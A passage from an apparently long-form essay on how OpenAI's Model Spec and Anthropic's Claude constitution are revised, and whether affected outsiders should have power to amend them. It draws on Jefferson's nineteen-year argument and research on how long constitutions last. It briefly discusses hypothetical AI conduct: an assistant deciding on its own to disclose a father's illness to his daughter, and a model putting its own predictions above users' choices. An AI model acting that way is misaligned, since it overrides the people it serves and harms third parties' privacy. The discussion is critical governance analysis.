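OpenAI's new text also covers preferences that people have not expressed. According to the text, a model undermines human agency if it privately decides "what future society should choose". GPT may point out consequences that a user has overlooked and encourage reflection, but it may not treat its prediction of what the user will decide as the user's decision. This rules out an assistant that tells a daughter about her father's illness because he would agree if he understood it better. It also seems to rule out a model that decides on its own to speak for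 people born in 2060.

The company has always presented the document as provisional. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) promised that it would be "continuously updated based on feedback and lessons from serving users". This wording does not clearly include people who are affected but never use the product. The same version includes the principle that "Humanity should be in control of how AI is used" and of how its behaviour is shaped. But OpenAI's own staff approve every amendment, so humanity has at most indirect control over the document.

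OpenAI later made revisability one of three tests of the document's success, provided the document does not become "an unstable moving target". The document usually describes behaviour the company expects to achieve within about three months, so it needs frequent revision even if nobody objects to it.

### Revising Claude's constitution

Anthropic published its first constitution for Claude in 2023, as a list of principles. In January 2026 it replaced the list with a long explanation of the character it wants Claude to have, because it expected models to do better if they understood the reasons behind their instructions. *Claude's new constitution* (2026) warns that Claude's answers may still fall short of the constitution's ideals.

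Askell and colleagues call the text "a perpetual work in progress" and expect parts of it to look "misguided and perhaps even deeply wrong in retrospect". They write that humanity does not have to get everything right in the transition to powerful AI, but must avoid "irrecoverable mistakes".

Askell and colleagues rely mainly on human oversight as a safeguard. They say Claude should not undermine people with proper authority who try to stop or correct it, even when it is confident that those people are mistaken. They rank this above Claude's other ethical values for now, because imperfect training may have given a model harmful values that nobody has noticed. The rule keeps the model open to correction, but mostly by Anthropic. A patient whose secret Claude disclosed could complain to the company but has no authority to require a change.

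Anthropic also decides what the document says. The process is fairly informal, much like that for other company matters. Staff discuss the text, and managers make the final decision. The outside experts and Claude models that commented on the January text had no vote. The preface by Askell and colleagues on the company's website in late November 2026 was almost identical in wording to January's.

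An amendment matters only if it changes the model, and developers can arrange this in different ways. They could train a model to do whatever the current document requires. The model would then follow any new rule as soon as it received it, even an atrocious one. Anthropic instead trains Claude to hold the values that the document describes. After an amendment, a model trained this way keeps its old values until the company retrains it.

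A model that cared about third parties might object if a future management removed their protections. But it might also be slow to accept a good amendment that group D had finally won. Mowshowitz thinks the October revision widened the contrast between OpenAI's rules of action and Anthropic's emphasis on character, so the two companies may face this problem in different forms.

### Whether affected people should have a right to amend

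Both companies listen to outsiders, but neither has given them any power over the text. *AI Alignment Has Two Problems. The Field Is Only Solving One*, an essay by a former manager of an online organisation called Arbitrum, objects that Anthropic could rewrite Claude's constitution tomorrow. Arbitrum's members vote on changes with digital tokens. Amending Arbitrum's constitution takes 37 days and requires 4.5% participation, while routine decisions take 27 days and require 3%.

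The essay goes too far in claiming that no external body reviewed Claude's constitution, since Anthropic thanks external reviewers, but its main complaint still holds. An article in Lawfare makes the related point that these documents lack democratic consent and that no independent court settles disputes about what they mean. If the city's assistant and a patient's family disagreed about how a principle applied, the family could not appeal to anyone outside the company that wrote it.

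People also need to understand a rule before they can object to it. Askell and colleagues wrote the constitution mainly for Claude and chose precision over accessibility. In the University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, Shany, a professor of law, argues that if Anthropic thought the public would find the text inaccessible, it should have produced a version suited to them.

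*The Enlightened Absolutists* (2026) connects the new constitution to an older worry that AI will concentrate power. In 2017 two of OpenAI's founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, urged Elon Musk not to adopt a structure that would let him "become a dictator if [he] chose to". A company that can remove the limits it wrote for itself raises a similar worry, even if its present leaders mean well.

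OpenAI replies that it has made changes after public feedback, and that written rules make it harder to change a model's behaviour quietly. The October revision partly supports the second point, because Mowshowitz published a detailed comparison within five days. But readers can compare only the texts, and can't see most of the training data or confirm that the model has no hidden exceptions.

The companies have also given up their copyright in these documents. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* explains that anyone may adapt and build on the company's rulebook, and Anthropic's constitution is free to use in the same way. A critic can therefore publish a better version, but only OpenAI can train GPT on it.

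A more serious defence is that a company is the wrong body to organise a vote on these matters. Legislatures already have elections, courts and long experience of resolving disagreements, and they can bind an unwilling company. This seems right for the most important rules, but some of the people affected would still have no say. An American law would leave out most of the people whom American models affect, and no legislature gives a vote to people who have not been born.

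Arbitrum's experience also suggests that a formal right of amendment is not enough. Only about a tenth of its members voted, and the essay describes one spending proposal that passed because its supporters held the most tokens. Arbitrum's waiting period looks more useful. OpenAI announced its October changes on the day it published them, so the public could comment only afterwards. A month's notice would be a small burden and would give people time to object, though it wouldn't help anyone who arrived after the month was over.

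### Jefferson's nineteen years

Political constitutions provide a much longer record of what happens when people have to live under rules that others chose. Thomas Jefferson thought that no one should have to live under such rules for long. In a September 1789 letter to James Madison, he argued that the earth belongs to the living and that the dead have no rights over it. A generation may make rules for itself, but once most of its members have died, those rules bind people who never agreed to them.

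Jefferson calculated from French mortality tables that half of all people aged 21 or over at a given moment would be dead in 18 years and 8 months, which he rounded to 19 years. He concluded that every constitution and law should expire after 19 years, and that enforcing one for longer would be "an act of force, and not of right".

In the city, people leave more often than they die. If 5% of residents moved away each year and newcomers replaced them, half of the people who chose the disclosure rule would be gone in about thirteen and a half years. Jefferson's calculation sets the length of the cycle by when a new majority forms, so people who join early, such as group D after one year, still have to wait for the cycle to end.

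He also considered the objection that later people can repeal a law they dislike. He thought repeal would be enough only if a majority could always get its way fairly and without obstruction. In practice, factions capture legislatures and representation is unequal, so a bad law can survive even when most people oppose it.

The city shows the difference that an expiry date makes. Suppose that it puts only the open rule and the consent rule to a vote after group D arrives. Two groups favour each. If the city needs a majority to amend the open rule, the tie keeps it in force. If the rule expires unless a majority renews it, the same tie ends it. (Under ordinary amendment, someone could still defeat the open rule by proposing the named rule, which three of the four groups prefer to it.)

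Madison answered in February 1790 that a government that expired at regular intervals would lose the respect that comes with age, and might leave a dangerous gap if people failed to agree on its successor. He also expected property to lose value as each deadline approached. And he pointed out that the dead leave improvements as well as burdens. The debts from the American Revolution, for example, paid for something that would benefit later generations.

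His worry about gaps also applies to the city, because the assistant would still have to answer or refuse if the open rule lapsed without a replacement. The designers could name a temporary rule in advance, preferably one under which the assistant discloses little.

### How long constitutions last

Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton collected data on more than 900 national constitutions written since 1789 for *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009). They estimated that half of all constitutions last no more than 19 years. The match with Jefferson's figure is a coincidence. Few of these constitutions expired on schedule, and many ended with a coup, a war or a change of regime.

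Constitutions that were easier to amend tended to last longer, up to a point, probably because people who can change a rule have less need to overthrow the whole system. This is encouraging for designers who rely on revisability, because it suggests that openness to change can make an arrangement more stable. Constitutions also lasted longer if the public had been involved in making them and if they were more detailed.

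But peaceful countries may find it easier both to agree on flexible rules and to keep their constitutions, so the flexible rules may not be why those constitutions last. In a 2015 article, Ginsburg and Melton also found that countries' past habits were a better predictor of how often they amended their constitutions than their formal amendment rules were. A company that has rarely changed its rules in response to outsiders may therefore not start just because it adopts a procedure for doing so.

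A constitution's long life is not always a good sign. The American constitution is the oldest national constitution still in force and one of the hardest to amend. Three quarters of the states have to ratify each amendment, usually after two thirds of each house of Congress has approved it. Until 1808, the constitution also banned any amendment that would have let Congress end the import of enslaved people.

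Enslaved people objected to slavery from the start, but they had no vote. The US Constitution still counted three fifths of them when allocating seats in the House of Representatives, which gave the states that enslaved them more power to block change. The Constitution could always be amended, but that power belonged mostly to people who did not suffer under slavery. The amendment abolishing slavery came in 1865, after generations had lived and died enslaved and a civil war had killed more than 600,000 people.

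### Harms that leave no complaint

All these cases are in the record because somebody objected and others noticed, so they probably make correction look easier than it is. Suppose 100 of a company's decisions harm people, and the people harmed complain about 50 of them. If the company reverses 40 of those 50 and none of the rest, a history based on complaints would show that it corrected 80% of its mistakes, when it actually corrected 40%.

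The record also can't show what would have happened if a reversal had been impossible. OpenAI knew it could restore GPT-4o quickly, which may have made it less careful about removing the model without warning in August 2025. If it had been unable to bring the model back, it might have consulted users first. Or it might have removed the model anyway, and most users might have stopped missing it by the autumn. It is even harder to say how American slavery would have ended under a constitution that was easier to amend.

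The city has a particular reason not to rely on complaints. A father may never learn that the assistant told his daughter about his illness, so he can't object even if he would have minded. The designers could regularly pick a random sample of patients whose relatives had asked about them, tell those patients exactly what the assistant disclosed, and ask whether they would have agreed. Some of these patients would first learn from this that their relatives knew.
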